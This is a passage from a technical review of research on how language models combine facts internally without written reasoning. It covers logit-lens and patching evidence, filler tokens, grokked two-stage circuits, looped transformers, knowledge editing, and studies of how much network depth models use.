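The noise also removes more than the trace of Tokyo, because it hides the subject and the replaced activation loses everything it had picked up about the Walkman. A more specific test would replace the trace of Tokyo at layer 4 with one of Paris and check whether the output moves toward Paris. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their interpretation of the early signal is still a hypothesis.

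The framework plausibly explains failures. When a model knew every fact but got the full question wrong, the later entities were less often readable in shallow layers, and the answer often failed to stand out in deep layers. The second problem resembles the failed queries in which Patchscopes could already find Yoko Ono at the last token.

But the framework is hard to refute, because a suitable choice of weights for the routes can produce almost any result. It can therefore also accommodate back-patching, written reasoning and the usual bridge-then-answer order. The framework would be much easier to test if the weights were predicted in advance, perhaps from how often a subject and an answer occur together in training text.

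### Several countries at once

Shalev, Feder and Goldstein (2024), in *Distributional reasoning in LLMs*, describe a milder departure from a strict chain, in which the model activates several intermediates at once instead of a single one. Asked for the first letter of the color of a common banana, a model might activate yellow, brown and green together, then y, b and g in matching proportions. It still does the first hop before the second.

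The researchers used 6,547 questions about the countries where celebrities were born, such as the country's capital or calling code. They tested four models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. At each layer, they used the logit lens to score 117 countries, and then tried to predict the model's final scores for all the possible answers with a linear map:

b ≈ Q · a

The vector a holds the country scores, b holds the answer scores, and Q is a matrix fitted separately for each of the 14 question types. If France scores 5 and Belgium 3, a simple Q for capitals would give Paris 5 and Brussels 3. The same Q has to work for every celebrity, because it represents only the second hop.

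From about two-thirds of the way through the network, the country scores explained more than half of the variation in the answer scores on average. In Llama 2 13B at layer 25 of 40, they explained 86% of the variation in the scores for the first digit of the calling code. Middle-layer scores for the countries also predicted the final answers better than middle-layer scores for the answers did.

The calling codes are the most convincing case, because the overlap between vectors such as those for France and Paris can't explain them.

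The map also worked for 100 made-up people, though less accurately. It explained over 30% of the variation on average, and 61% for calling codes. An invented person has no birthplace for the model to have learned, so the model presumably infers some countries from the name and then gives answers consistent with them.

This supports a version of the parallel-candidates account in which the stages keep their order. Country scores rise in the middle layers and fall as the answer scores overtake them, unlike the case where Tokyo appears before Sony. The evidence is only correlational, as Shalev and colleagues point out. A causal test could raise Belgium's score in a middle layer while leaving France's unchanged. If the model carries both candidates through the second hop, the score for Brussels should rise by roughly the amount Q predicts.

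### Three hops without written reasoning

Newer models can answer some long questions that are hard to answer by association. In one three-hop question, Greenblatt asks for the flower of the U.S. state that was the nth to join the union, where n is Pushkin's age at death. Pushkin died at 37, Nebraska was the 37th state, and its flower is goldenrod. Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly without writing out any steps.

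Gemini answered 18% of the three-hop questions correctly without filler and 34% with it, well below its scores on two hops. Claude Opus 4 went from 5% to 7% on three hops, and GPT-4 reached only 3.9%.

Missing facts can't explain why the scores fall so quickly. Claude Opus 4.5 got 99.7% of the single facts right and 96.8% of the full questions when it could write out its reasoning, but it was near chance on four-hop questions when it couldn't.

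The number of steps also doesn't fully explain why these questions are hard. Greenblatt gave Opus 4.5 tables with every fact it might need, so that each hop required only finding a matching entry. When he repeated the question and the tables, the model answered all the two- and three-hop questions correctly and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. Opus 4.5 has enough layers for four simple lookups in the prompt, but recalling a fact from memory seems to take more layers than a lookup does. This fits the finding that Llama 2 uses most of its layers to recall one fact about Mozart.

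A comparison between parallel and sequential lookups supports the same conclusion. A model can look up two numbers in parallel and add them, but if it has to name the element whose atomic number equals the sum, it needs the sum first. With repeated questions, Opus 4.5 added two recalled numbers, such as an atomic number and an age at death, correctly 85.7% of the time, but named the element only 7.3% of the time. Gemini, with filler, fell from 89.0% to 36.0%. The two sets of questions used slightly different facts, but that is unlikely to explain such large drops.

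### GPT-6 Astra gets further along the chain

In September 2026, Subramani tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 puzzles and told them to answer immediately. Four of the puzzles start at different points on the same chain. In the shortest, the model has to work out which inventor gave Belgrade's airport its name (Tesla), count the letters in that surname, and name the element with that atomic number (boron). The longer versions replace "Belgrade" with a description.

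| Where the question starts | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The farthest-downstream capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

The steady fall suggests that Astra resolves at least some of the descriptions instead of jumping from a familiar word to the answer. But each row is a single question that Subramani ran 20 or 50 times, so the percentages measure how reliably the model answers that question, not how well it answers four-hop questions in general. The difference between 70% and 62% is too small to mean much. Subramani estimates that Astra can handle roughly four to five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, compared with two to three for Sol.

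The change is just as clear when the prompt supplies the links. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that Astra scored 100% on 1,000 lookup questions with up to ten hops, while GPT-5.5 scored 63%.

Subramani suspects that Astra does better because it is a looped transformer, which sends its vectors through the same layers more than once. A second pass would give a model another chance to retrieve facts stored in early layers, much as back-patching and back attention did for Llama. Raschka says the architecture is partly rumor, and neither source has measurements from inside Astra. If the explanation is right, the order in which Astra stores its facts matters much less than it does for the toy model of the Dallas question.

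### What a row of dots can do

Filler tokens, such as counting to 300, can help a model reason even though they add no information about the question. Repeating the question helps about as much. According to *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, models released before 2024 gained nothing from filler, but it raised Opus 4.5's accuracy on fairly easy competition math from 45% to 51%. Filler still helps Astra, whose accuracy on competition math rose by about 12 percentage points with 500 filler tokens, from a baseline of 77%.

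Filler adds positions but no layers, so it can't extend the longest chain the model can compute. But it can help with parallel work, because the model can retrieve one fact at one position and a second at another, then collect both at the answer position.

Brauer and colleagues looked for this division of labor in two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. Their gains from filler varied a lot by task:

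| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Add two recalled atomic numbers | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Give a letter of a recalled name | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Solve a small system of equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

Filler made of dots, numbers or the alphabet worked about equally well, but scrambled sequences helped less. Filler placed before the question didn't help, which makes sense because a token can't process a question that comes after it.

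The changes in attention were consistent with the filler tokens relaying information from the question to the answer position. Without filler, the answer position in DeepSeek's layer 40 directed up to about 16% of its attention to the question. With filler, this fell to 3% or 4%, while 13% to 18% went to the filler tokens, which in turn attended to the question.

When the model had to add two atomic numbers, the first number was most readable at the early dots, the second at later dots, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When the model answered incorrectly, both numbers were still readable but the sum was missing, so it had recalled the facts but failed to combine them.

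### A four-step calculation, spread over positions

The equations are closer to a chain. In one problem, the first variable is 50, the second is twice the first minus 21, and the answer is twice the second minus 29. The successive results are 50, 100, 79, 158 and 129. The numbers are random, so the model can't have memorized the answer or reached it by association.

Without filler, DeepSeek resolved the chain at the answer position. The starting values were readable in earlier layers and the answer in later ones, as sequential composition predicts, even though the task had more steps than most of the factual questions. This makes Llama's four-hop result look more like an effect of the questions being guessable than a general property of long chains.

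With 25 dots, the same values appeared in the same order through the layers, but across many positions. When the model wrote out its reasoning instead, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. This comparison comes from plots that combine 500 problems, and the researchers don't claim that the two kinds of computation are different algorithms.

To test whether the model uses the information stored at the dots, the researchers transplanted the keys and values that later tokens read from those positions, moving them from one prompt to another. In one experiment, the two prompts added the same number to different recalled facts, such as an age at death. Transplanting the keys and values of 100 dots moved the source prompt's answer from about 96th place to 11th among the possible next tokens, and it came first in 13% of cases. For the equations, the source prompt's answer moved from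 about 236th place to 15th and came first in 6% of cases.

The effect also depended on position. With two atomic numbers and 50 dots, transplanting only the 12 positions where the first number was readable produced 93% of the rank shift from transplanting the whole region. The other 41 positions had little effect.

These transplants show that the answer depends on the dots, but they can't fully distinguish whether the dots carry an intermediate value or a finished answer. Both prompts in a pair add the same number, so transplanting the recalled fact or the completed sum would favor the same output. Pairing prompts that add different numbers would separate the two cases. If the dots supply only the fact, the model should add it to the number in the receiving prompt and give a sum that is correct for neither prompt, like "Bern" in the geography experiments on Gemma.

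## Invented and edited facts: when training produces the two stages

Inventing the facts rules out memorized answers. It also lets researchers control which facts appear alone in the training data and which appear combined, and track when the two stages develop.

### A circuit that forms long after the model fits its data

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained eight-layer transformers on a random network of 2,000 entities. Each entity had 20 relations to others, giving 40,000 single facts. A two-hop question had three tokens, equivalent to "Dallas, state, capital", and the model had to produce the answer as the fourth.

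The training data included every fact on its own, but the researchers built two-hop training questions from only 95% of the facts. The model sees these practiced facts both alone and combined, but sees the other 5%, the isolated facts, only alone.

In the main experiment, the model fit its training data after about 14,000 steps. Until then, it had correctly answered at most 9.2% of new questions that combined facts it had practiced. After about 50 times as many steps, it answered almost all of them correctly. Researchers call this delayed improvement "grokking".

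By the end of training, the model had a two-stage circuit. The lower layers looked up the first fact and stored the bridge entity at the first relation's token by layer 5. The upper layers combined this entity with the second relation to find the answer.

When the model had just fit its training data, the bridge was already readable with the logit lens at layer 5, but changing the vector there had little effect on the answer. That effect grew only during the long phase of training that followed. The logit lens alone would have suggested that the model was using the two stages much earlier in training than it was.

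Wang and colleagues attribute the change to how much the model has to store. Memorizing the 273,600 two-hop training questions along with the 40,000 single facts takes 313,600 entries. Storing each single fact twice, once in the lower layers and once in the upper layers, takes at most 80,000. Training with weight decay, which penalizes large weights, favors the more compact solution. Stronger weight decay made the change happen sooner, as this explanation predicts.

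The ratio of two-hop questions to single facts also mattered, while the total amount of data did not. With 18 two-hop questions per practiced fact instead of 7.2, the model reached 96.7% on new questions before it had finished fitting its training data, so a long delay is not essential. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) reports that grokking and the two-stage circuit can occur without each other, at least in transformers that share weights between layers.

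The circuit never worked for questions that combined two isolated facts, even after 2 million steps. The model still identified the bridge, but its upper layers had no copy of the second fact, and nothing in training had required one.

A comparison task supports this explanation. The model learned people's ages and had to determine which of two people was younger. It could look up both ages at the same time in the lower layers and compare them in the upper layers, so it needed only one copy of each fact. On this task, the same kind of transformer did generalize to isolated facts.

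### Four combinations of practiced and isolated facts

The August 2026 study *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* used similar data but tested each hop separately. Each test's name has one letter per hop, in order, where I (in-distribution) means a practiced fact and O (out-of-distribution) means an isolated one.

| Test | First fact | Second fact | Accuracy of an ordinary transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
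| Test-II | Practiced | Practiced | About 100% |
| Test-OI | Isolated | Practiced | Over 80% |
| Test-IO | Practiced | Isolated | About 0% |
| Test-OO | Isolated | Isolated | About 0% |

An isolated fact can therefore serve as the first hop but not as the second. The model succeeded on Test-OI late, after it had mastered Test-II, which may be why this success doesn't appear in every study. Johnston and colleagues' models needed practice with each fact in the position where the question used it, even when that was the first position.

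*How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) shows that a model learns to use a fact as the second hop only if its training questions use the fact there. The researchers removed some facts from the second position in the training questions but left them elsewhere in the data. The model then failed on new questions that used those facts second. It learned to use the remaining facts earlier if they appeared more often as second hops.

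### Why an isolated first hop can work

The model learns all single facts in its lower layers, including the isolated ones, so it can always get from Dallas to Texas. The upper layers then use the vector for "Texas" to look up the answer. If that vector is different when the model reaches Texas from Dallas than from Houston, a lookup that works for one might fail for the other. The representations are aligned when the two vectors are similar enough for the same lookup to work on both.

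The August study tested this by replacing the bridge's vector at layer 5 with one from another fact with the same answer. In the Dallas question, this would mean using the "Texas" vector from a prompt about Houston and checking whether the model still answers "Austin". The study also replaced the vector at the second relation with one from a question with a different answer, so the new vector couldn't already contain "Austin". Replacing the bridge's vector with noise lowered accuracy, confirming that the model needed it.

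Early in training, the swaps usually failed. Swaps from practiced facts began to work as accuracy on Test-II rose, and those from isolated facts later, as accuracy on Test-OI rose. The matching timing is only a correlation, but the successful swaps show directly that the upper layers can use a bridge vector from a different fact.

The isolated facts probably become aligned because they share answers with practiced ones. Even if Dallas → Texas is isolated, other facts that lead to Texas appear in two-hop questions, and the model can reuse the representation of Texas it learned from those.

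### Why an isolated second hop fails

Suppose Texas → Austin is isolated, so it appears in training only as "Texas, capital". Because "Texas" is in the prompt, the lower layers can look up "Austin", and the upper layers only have to output it. In the Dallas question, "Texas" is not available until layer 5, so the upper layers have to do the lookup, which they never learned to do for this fact.

Blocking attention in three layers at a time showed this division between the layers. For single facts, cutting the relation's token off from the entity greatly reduced accuracy when done in the lower layers, but had little effect in layers 6 to 8. For two-hop questions, cutting the second relation off from the bridge had almost no effect in the lower layers, but in layers 6 to 8 it reduced accuracy to nearly zero.

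The researchers also fitted a linear map from the vector at layer 5 to the final vector. The map worked almost perfectly for single facts and much less well for two-hop questions. They take this as evidence that the upper layers only pass on an answer for single facts but reason for two-hop questions. This adds little to the attention result, because the last token of a two-hop question hasn't received the bridge by layer 5, so no map from that token alone could produce the right answer.

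A repair experiment provides much stronger evidence. After normal training, the researchers trained only layers 6 to 8 on the isolated facts. Instead of the words "Texas" and "capital", these layers received the vectors that represent them at layer 5 in two-hop questions. Accuracy on Test-IO and Test-OO rose substantially after 7,750 steps of this extra training, compared with 3.5 million steps of normal training. The extra training included no two-hop questions about the isolated facts. The model could already find the bridge, and mainly lacked a copy of the second fact in its later layers that the bridge's vector could trigger.

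### Running the same layers twice

A looped transformer doesn't need a second copy of each fact. The August study tested one that ran the same four layers twice instead of using eight different layers.

In the Dallas question, the second pass has to get from Texas to Austin using a computed vector for Texas, although the model learned that fact from the word "Texas" in a prompt. Looping encourages the model to represent the computed entity and the word in the same way. At the start of the second pass, the bridge's vector had a cosine similarity of 0.81 with the vector for the same entity when it appears as a word at the start of the first pass. The corresponding similarity in an ordinary transformer was about zero.

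The study tested looped models based on GPT-2 and Llama, using both symbols and natural-language facts from Wikidata:

| Looped model and data | Test-II | Test-OI | Test-IO | Test-OO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, symbols | 100% | 97% | 97% | 84% |
| Llama, symbols | 100% | 99% | 83% | 54% |
| GPT, Wikidata | 100% | 98% | 79% | 66% |
| Llama, Wikidata | 99% | 98% | 74% | 62% |

These are large gains over the near-zero scores on the last two tests, but the fix is incomplete. The exact figures are uncertain because the appendix gives different ones for a GPT-style looped model, about 80% on Test-OI and 60% on Test-OO. Models with more layers did better, so the table may use a deeper one.

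The Wikidata test is still somewhat artificial. The researchers chose a densely connected set of facts around 100 people so that they could include 7.2 two-hop questions per practiced fact. They cite a minimum ratio of about 5.4 for grokking, and a ratio of only about 0.5 in an existing multi-hop dataset. The circuit may therefore form less easily from ordinary collections of facts.

In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) found the same benefit in a separate experiment. A model that ran its four layers once never learned to combine isolated facts. With two runs through the same layers, it learned to after about 7,000 passes through the training data, and with four runs, after about 2,000. An ordinary eight-layer transformer, which has the same total depth as two runs, also failed, even though the bridge could be found with the logit lens. Extra depth alone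 therefore doesn't explain the improvement.

*DiscoLoop* (2026) suggests why looping is only a partial repair. Even in a looped model, the vector computed for "Texas" doesn't fully match the word's input vector. When the researchers decoded the bridge and inserted its word vector between passes, the remaining gap between practiced and isolated facts almost disappeared without further training. They then built a model that feeds back both the computed vector and the decoded word, which is a bit like letting the model write down "Texas" between the two hops.

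### Teaching the second hop by moving a fact one place

Venuto and Venuto (2026) found in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* that an ordinary transformer can also learn to use isolated facts when only the format of the training data changes. In "Dallas, state, capital", the bridge forms at the second token and "capital" is the third. In the single fact "Texas, capital", the words are the first and second tokens. The researchers added a version with a meaningless token in front, "blank, Texas, capital", which moves the words to the second and third positions, where the second hop needs them.

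On a small network of 200 entities and 20 relations, the model's accuracy on two-hop questions that combined isolated facts rose from near zero to 100%. Isolated facts are those that never appeared in a two-hop question during training.

The extra token was not enough by itself. The method failed when only the isolated facts had the new format, and when the researchers removed all two-hop questions from the training data. Giving the new format to only some of the isolated facts produced a partial improvement. Venuto and Venuto suggest that the practiced facts, which appear both in the new format and in two-hop questions, teach the model to treat the two as equivalent. Reading the bridge and swapping it would show whether the model applies the circuit it learned from the practiced facts.

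The result is less certain at a larger scale. With 2,000 entities and 200 relations, accuracy rose much more slowly and was still not perfect when training ended. The researchers expect more training to close the gap, but they didn't have the computing resources to test this.

A model can succeed on isolated facts without taking two steps. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) describes another small change to the data, adding examples that map each bridge entity to itself. Models could then answer new two-hop questions, but apparently through a direct association between the subject and the answer. Venuto and Venuto tried a version of this with 20 relations and no two-hop training questions, and accuracy stayed at zero.

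### Invented facts in pretrained models

All these models started with no knowledge. Balesni and colleagues instead taught invented facts to Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o, which were already trained on ordinary text. A typical pair of facts was that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in the city of Showing. The test question was where Russ's spouse was born.

There were 693 such chains. For 450 of them, Balesni and colleagues trained the models on the single facts and on the two-hop question, answered both with and without written reasoning. For the other 243, they trained the models only on the single facts. The models learned these facts and could usually combine them when they wrote out the intermediate step, but their answers were no better than chance when they didn't.

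The researchers tried to force the facts into the right order of layers, which failed as described earlier. They also trained layer 10 of Llama to represent the spouse at the end of the description. Llama learned to do this for the training questions but not for new people.

The result was different when one of the facts was real. For example, the researchers taught Llama 3 8B that a fictional person's favorite programming language is Scala, then asked who created that person's favorite language. The model had already learned that Martin Odersky created Scala. Across 17 sets of invented facts, it recalled the invented facts more than 99% of the time and the real facts about 65% of the time, and it answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly.

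If the model always combined the facts it knew, it would have answered roughly 64% of the questions correctly. Its score is much lower but is still good evidence of two-step reasoning, because no existing text could connect the fictional person with Odersky. Fine-tuning also included no two-hop questions, so the model must have learned to combine facts before then.

Balesni and colleagues don't explain why the two experiments differ, but the results from small transformers suggest a reason. A question with two invented facts resembles Test-OO, where ordinary transformers fail, while a question in which only the first fact is invented resembles Test-OI, where they can succeed. A model has probably seen Scala's creator mentioned in many contexts, including some that refer to the language indirectly, so it may have a copy of that fact in its later layers. It has not seen Hay's birthplace in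 such varied contexts.

This explanation predicts that a real first fact followed by an invented second one should fail. The researchers tested only the opposite order, so their results can't confirm it.

The same explanation accounts for why placing facts in the right layers did not fix the problem. The later layers learned Hay's birthplace from prompts that contained the word "Hay", but in the two-hop question they received whatever vector the earlier layers produced for Russ's spouse. Balesni and colleagues similarly propose that a vector that is good for outputting "Hay" is not necessarily good for looking up facts about Hay. These two kinds of vector had near-zero similarity in the August study's ordinary transformer, which supports their proposal.

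The training data may also have included too few two-hop questions for the models to learn a general method. It had one for every two single facts in a practiced chain, far below the ratio the small transformers needed.

Models did better when both invented facts appeared in the same training document. They may have learned a direct link from Russ to Showing, since the two names occurred close together. Accuracy fell to chance when facts about ten other chains separated the two facts, although the model still gave the right answers somewhat more probability than random ones. Llama also did better than chance when the facts were in the prompt, where attention can copy them without a lookup in the MLPs.

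### Each extra hop needs many more examples

In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) measured how many training questions a model needs for longer chains. They trained GPT-2-style models on 500 invented people and 20 relations, with questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" The training data also included each fact on its own.

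| Length of chain | Training questions | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Two hops | 20,000 | 99.9% |
| Three hops | 100,000 | 4.9% |
| Three hops | 200,000 | 94.6% |
| Four hops | 1,000,000 | 6.3% |
| Four hops | 2,000,000 | 100% |

The number of questions needed therefore grew about tenfold with each hop. The researchers tested only a few dataset sizes, so the exact thresholds could be lower. In a smaller world with 250 people and 10 relations, three hops needed 5 times as many questions as two hops, and four hops needed 20 times as many.

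Most of the growth seems to come from the number of possible combinations. With 20 relations, there are 400 ways to choose two in order and 160,000 ways to choose four. When the researchers allowed only one relation for each of the first two hops, the model learned four-hop questions from 20,000 examples.

The model didn't need training on every combination. In the larger world, the training sets covered 50% of the 40,000 possible two-hop questions and 12.5% of the 16 million possible four-hop ones. The four-hop set therefore had more examples, even though it covered a smaller share of the possible questions.

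These conditions are also favorable, because the researchers arranged the people in levels and every question starts at the bottom, so each fact always appears at the same hop. The test questions are therefore new combinations of facts that the model has mostly practiced in the right position, as in Test-II. Questions about isolated facts would presumably be harder.

Probes on the four-hop model detected the intermediate people, each in a deeper layer than the last. Starting with short chains and gradually adding longer ones considerably reduced the data needed. Mixing short and long chains helped much less.

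### People who never appear in a combined sentence

Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, used text closer to ordinary language to test the role of practice. They trained GPT-2 models from scratch on biographies they wrote of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. The models correctly answered 97% of questions about single facts, but almost none that combined two facts, such as "When was Y's closest friend born?"

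The researchers then divided the people into two groups. They added text with two-hop facts about the first group, in nine formats, and kept only the ordinary biographies for the second. They fine-tuned the models on questions about 75% of the first group and tested them on everyone else.

With the best format, accuracy on two-hop questions was 76% for the remaining people in the first group. For the second group, it was 1% or 2% with every format. Forgetting doesn't explain this failure. Some formats made the models forget single facts about the second group, but with the best format they still got 82% of those facts right.

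Accuracy stayed at 2% with only texts that named the friend. Texts that left the friend unnamed, as the test questions do, raised it to 54% when written as ordinary sentences and 71% when written in a compact database format.

The 76% may not reflect two-step reasoning, since the added text could have stated many of the two-hop answers directly. Karmim and colleagues suggest that the models learned associations about particular people rather than a general way to combine facts. Every model also scored only 1% or 2% on three-hop questions.

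The researchers overstate their result when they conclude that exposure to combined facts is necessary. Each person's friends and enemies belong to that person's own group, so both facts in a question about the second group are isolated, as in Test-OO. The experiment therefore can't test whether the model could go from an isolated fact about someone in the second group to a practiced fact about someone in the first. Four months later, Venuto and Venuto also got an ordinary transformer to combine facts that were never combined in its training, though only with artificial symbols.

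### Why an edited fact can leave the old answer in place

Knowledge editing changes a fact in a trained model without retraining it from scratch. ROME, a well-known method, rewrites an association in a single MLP layer. The edited model often answers the direct question correctly but doesn't use the new fact in longer questions.

Suppose someone edits layer 5 of a 32-layer model to make Houston the capital of Texas. In "The capital of Texas is", the word "Texas" is present from the start, so the edited layer can supply "Houston". In the Dallas question, "Texas" might appear only at layer 9. The edited layer has already run by then, and a copy of the old fact in a later layer can still supply "Austin". This explanation fits the earlier finding that edits in early layers worked best for first hops and edits in late layers worked best for second hops.

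Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, looked for the parts of a model that such edits miss. They compared the single-hop question about Crytek, the developer of the game *Crysis 2*, with a two-hop question about the language associated with the game's developer. In the 36-layer GPT-2 Large, the parts that mattered only for the two-hop question were mostly in the middle and late layers.

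Across 100 two-hop questions, attention heads that mainly affected the bridge tended to come earlier than those that mainly affected the answer, though many heads affected both. This supports the two-stage account, but it doesn't show that the later parts store an old copy of the edited fact.

The editing method MCircKE first finds the relevant circuit. It compares a two-hop prompt about one person with the same prompt about another, and estimates how much each connection in the model contributes to the difference in the answer. It keeps the few thousand connections with the highest scores and trains small changes only in the components they link. The edit can therefore affect several layers along the route to the answer.

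The researchers tested this on MQuAKE, the same family of questions that Liu and colleagues used for long chains. The scores show how often the edited models gave the new answer:

| Method | GPT-2 XL, direct | GPT-2 XL, multi-hop | GPT-J, direct | GPT-J, multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 61.5% | 12.5% | 52.5% | 23.2% |
| Fine-tuning with small added matrices (LoRA) | 52.9% | 25.6% | 47.6% | 9.8% |
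| Training on generated multi-hop examples (CaKE) | 76.7% | 40.5% | 85.3% | 56.3% |
| MCircKE | 73.9% | 49.0% | 85.2% | 59.3% |

A second, unedited copy of the fact would explain why ROME scores much lower on multi-hop questions than on direct ones. But a model that can't chain the facts at all would also score low on multi-hop questions. Counting how often the edited model gives the answer that follows from the old fact would distinguish the two explanations.

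The multi-hop scores may also partly reflect guessing, as Llama's scores probably did on this dataset. On GPT-2 XL, MCircKE scored higher on four-hop questions (45.5%) than on three-hop ones (39.0%).

MCircKE also benefits from information that an editor might not have in practice. It finds the circuit with a prompt that chains the edited fact to other facts, and writing that prompt requires knowing at least one way people will use the new fact. Mapping the circuit with one chain and testing the edit on a different one would show how far the change spreads.

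CaKE trains the model on examples that use the new fact in longer chains, without mapping a circuit, so the model practices using the fact instead of learning it in isolation. On GPT-J, CaKE came within 3 percentage points of MCircKE on multi-hop questions, so this practice may achieve much of what editing the circuit directly does.

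## Family-relation chains and arithmetic: whether longer problems use more layers

In small transformers trained on four-hop questions, each later hop used deeper layers. Researchers disagree about whether large pretrained models also use more layers for longer chains. The main study against this idea measures how much each layer matters across long answers, while the main study in favor looks at a single word.

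### Stages of a forward pass

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, propose that a forward pass has four stages:

- Detokenization: the first layers combine neighboring tokens into words and names.
- Feature engineering: layers up to about the middle add facts and other properties, with little progress toward the next word.
- Prediction ensembling: from about the middle, many neurons together raise the scores of plausible next words.
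- Residual sharpening: the last layers remove what no longer helps the prediction.

GPT-2, Pythia and Phi models kept 72% to 95% of their accuracy on ordinary text when one layer was deleted or two neighboring layers were swapped. But changes to the first layer were catastrophic, and so was swapping the last two layers in Pythia.

These interventions distinguish the layers at both ends of the network from those in the middle. The evidence for the boundary between the second and third stages is weaker, consisting of logit lens readings and counts of neurons whose weights promote or suppress particular words. Lad and colleagues call the boundaries fuzzy and note that factual recall may proceed differently.

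The harmless swaps don't rule out sequential composition, even though it depends on order. Swapping layers 12 and 13 would break the Dallas question only if the two lookups were in exactly those layers. Very few tokens in ordinary text also need a chain of facts.

*A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) divides the network into three parts. Shallow layers process local information and recall facts, intermediate layers do most of the reasoning, and deep layers refine the output. The causal evidence it cites mostly concerns the intermediate layers, where boosting or suppressing certain neurons improved or harmed reasoning. The division is loose, since the survey associates bridge entities with both shallow and intermediate layers.

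Other layer-by-layer evidence is purely correlational. In *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained probes to find the correct multiple-choice option just before a model answers. On two knowledge tests, the probes could find it in the middle-to-late layers. On two reasoning tests, they stayed close to the baseline in two of three models. The researchers acknowledge that they ran no causal tests. They also found that adding "Answer:" to the end of every prompt considerably changed the benchmarks' ranking by activity in the lowest layers, so differences between tasks can come from prompt format.

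### What most layers do on most text

Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, argue that most layers do similar work and reduce the error by averaging. In Pythia 410M, the middle layers changed the vectors of 99.6% of tokens by small, fairly even amounts. The researchers also fitted a formula for a model's prediction error, or loss, to about 200 data points from an earlier scaling study:

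loss = a/m^α + b/L^β + c/D^γ + loss₀

Here m is the width of the model, L the number of layers and D the amount of training data. The other letters are fitted constants, and loss₀ is the error that no model can remove. The estimate for β was 1.2 ± 0.3. If β is about 1, doubling the number of layers halves the part of the loss that comes from limited depth.

This is good evidence about the average token, but we can't conclude much from it about two-hop questions. If one token in a thousand needs a chain of lookups, the layers that perform it will hardly affect the average.

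### Skipping layers in Llama 3.1 70B

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, tested directly whether later layers build on earlier ones. Their main experiments use the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B and math word problems:

1. Run a prompt and record what each layer adds to the residual stream.
2. Run it again but skip one layer, so that its input passes unchanged to the next.
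3. Measure how much the contribution of each later layer changes, relative to its normal size.
4. Keep the largest change over all tokens and prompts, since a deep computation may need a particular layer only rarely.

Skipping a layer in the first half strongly affected later layers, while skipping one in the second half changed the model's predictions about as much but affected later layers much less. The late layers therefore matter, but they seem to work largely independently of one another.

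In a second version, the researchers skipped a layer only for the tokens up to a chosen position and measured the effect only on later tokens. Skipping a layer in the second half of the network then had almost no effect, except for a few layers at the very top.

Other measurements changed at about the same depth, near the middle of the model. The layers' contributions became smaller relative to the residual stream and began to strengthen what was already there instead of erasing it. Logit lens predictions also began to match the final prediction. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half of the layers mainly refines the prediction of the current token.

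The results were similar in the 8B and 405B versions of Llama 3.1 and, less markedly, in Qwen 3 8B and 14B. But in Qwen 3 32B, the early layers seemed to work independently, and information from earlier tokens was combined only from around layer 40 onward, largely through a single layer.

### Erasing a number partway through

The researchers also tested up to which layer a model needs each part of a problem. They used residual erasure, which replaces one token's vector after a given layer with an average vector from math problems, and checked whether the answer's probabilities changed.

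If a model worked through an arithmetic problem step by step, the numbers used in later steps should matter until deeper layers. In Llama, all the numbers mattered about equally until the middle of the network, and then none of them mattered much. Csordás and colleagues take this as evidence that the model doesn't compose the steps. The result for a two-hop question was less clear, but there too the second half of the network showed little effect.

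However, a token stops mattering once other positions have copied its information, which may be well before they use it. The last token could collect all the numbers by the middle layers and then do the steps in order in the later ones. Erasure alone can't rule this out, but the layer-skipping results count against it, because the late layers would then depend on one another.

### A depth score that stays flat

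To compare many problems, the researchers reduced the layer-skipping results to one number:

depth score = Σ(l · e_l) / Σ e_l

l is the layer number and e_l is the effect of skipping that layer on later tokens. In a four-layer model with effects of 3, 3, 1 and 1, the score is (3 + 6 + 3 + 4) / 8 = 2. If the effects are 1, 1, 3 and 3, the score is 3.

They calculated the score for 20 random examples at each number of hops in MQuAKE and at each difficulty level in MATH, a set of competition-style problems. The score didn't rise with the number of hops or the difficulty level. The result was the same for the smaller Llama model and the Qwen 3 models.

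The flat score on MQuAKE might only mean that the models take shortcuts instead of chaining the facts, as Llama 3 8B's layer-order inversion on the same dataset suggests. On MATH, harder problems usually need longer solutions, but each token may be no harder to produce, in which case the model wouldn't need more layers per token.

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, extended this work to Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They defined "effective depth" as the point where a model switches from computing to refining, and located it in three ways. For the instruction-tuned 32B model, it fell at these fractions of the network:

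| Sign that refinement has begun | Common sense (HellaSwag) | Grade-school math (GSM8K) | Competition math (AIME 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers start to strengthen existing information | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Distance from the final prediction has halved | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Top five words begin to match the final ones | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

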